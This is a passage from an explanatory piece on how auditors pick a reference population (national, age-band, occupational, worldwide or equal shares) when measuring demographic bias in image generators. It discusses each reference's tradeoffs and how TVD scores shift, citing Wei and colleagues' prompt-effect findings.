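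A national reference suits an audit for users in one country because it shows whether the people in the images resemble the population those users live among. Many governments publish the figures. But a company that sells one generator in Kenya and South Korea would need different results for each, and a prompt that names neither country doesn't indicate which population to match. Auditors can add "in Kenya" to the prompt, but then they are measuring how the generator depicts Kenya, not whom it shows by default.

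The age range of the reference population also affects the result. Most of these generators mainly show young adults, and young Americans are less likely to be White than older ones. Comparing the racial makeup of the images with that of Americans of all ages therefore mixes up age bias and racial bias. A reference population limited to people aged 20 to 39 would separate them.

Using the people who work in an occupation as the reference population helps auditors distinguish a generator's bias from existing inequality. If 30% of the people in a job are women and a generator shows women in 10% of its images, it has exaggerated the imbalance. A company that promises realistic pictures could reasonably use this standard. But a generator that matched the legal profession exactly would still show a child very few Black lawyers, and auditors would find no bias. Auditors also can't use occupational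 figures as a reference for prompts such as "a competent person".

The case for a worldwide reference is that people use these generators everywhere, and no country has a special claim to be the default. A worldwide reference also keeps auditors from treating a mostly White population as normal just because they live in one. Its main weakness is in the data, where nearly three quarters of the world's population falls into Wei and colleagues' "Asian" and "Others" groups, each of which covers many peoples who look different and live in different places. Images that matched the worldwide proportions perfectly could still leave out most of these peoples, and would show users a mix of people that resembles hardly any real town or workplace.

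Equal shares need no population data and don't carry over inequalities from the job market. They also make small groups visible. In the invented national reference, only 3% of people are Middle Eastern, so a user who generated ten pictures matching it would usually see none. With equal shares, they would see two on average.

However, equal shares depend heavily on the list of groups. Each group's target is 20% with five groups, 25% with four and about 14% with FairFace's seven. If the auditor in the invented example merges the White and Middle Eastern groups and gives the resulting four groups equal targets, the TVD rises from 0.30 to 0.45. The rule about merging still holds, because the auditor has also changed the reference. If the merged group had kept its combined target of 40%, the TVD would have stayed at 0.30.

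Splitting a group has a similar effect. When each listed group gets an equal share, listing East Asian and South Asian people separately gives Asian people twice the target of any other group. People who favour equal shares therefore need to explain why the listed groups deserve equal weight. Choosing the list for another reason, such as classifier accuracy, doesn't justify equal weight. This problem is smaller with only two gender labels, because equal shares are close to the real population.

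Auditors can also publish the shares without an outside reference, which makes sense when they want to let readers choose one or when they are studying the effect of a prompt. For their main question, Wei and colleagues compared each generator with its own results for the neutral prompt. Adding "angry" moved the shares of gender, race and age by an average TVD of 0.48, compared with 0.17 for "happy". With "disgusted", the average White share rose from 49.0% to 81.4%, and the Asian share fell from 26.3% to 2.1%.

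These comparisons also avoid some of the mismatch with census data, because the same software labelled both sets of images. But like the comparison of two jobs in France, they can't detect a bias that affects every prompt equally.
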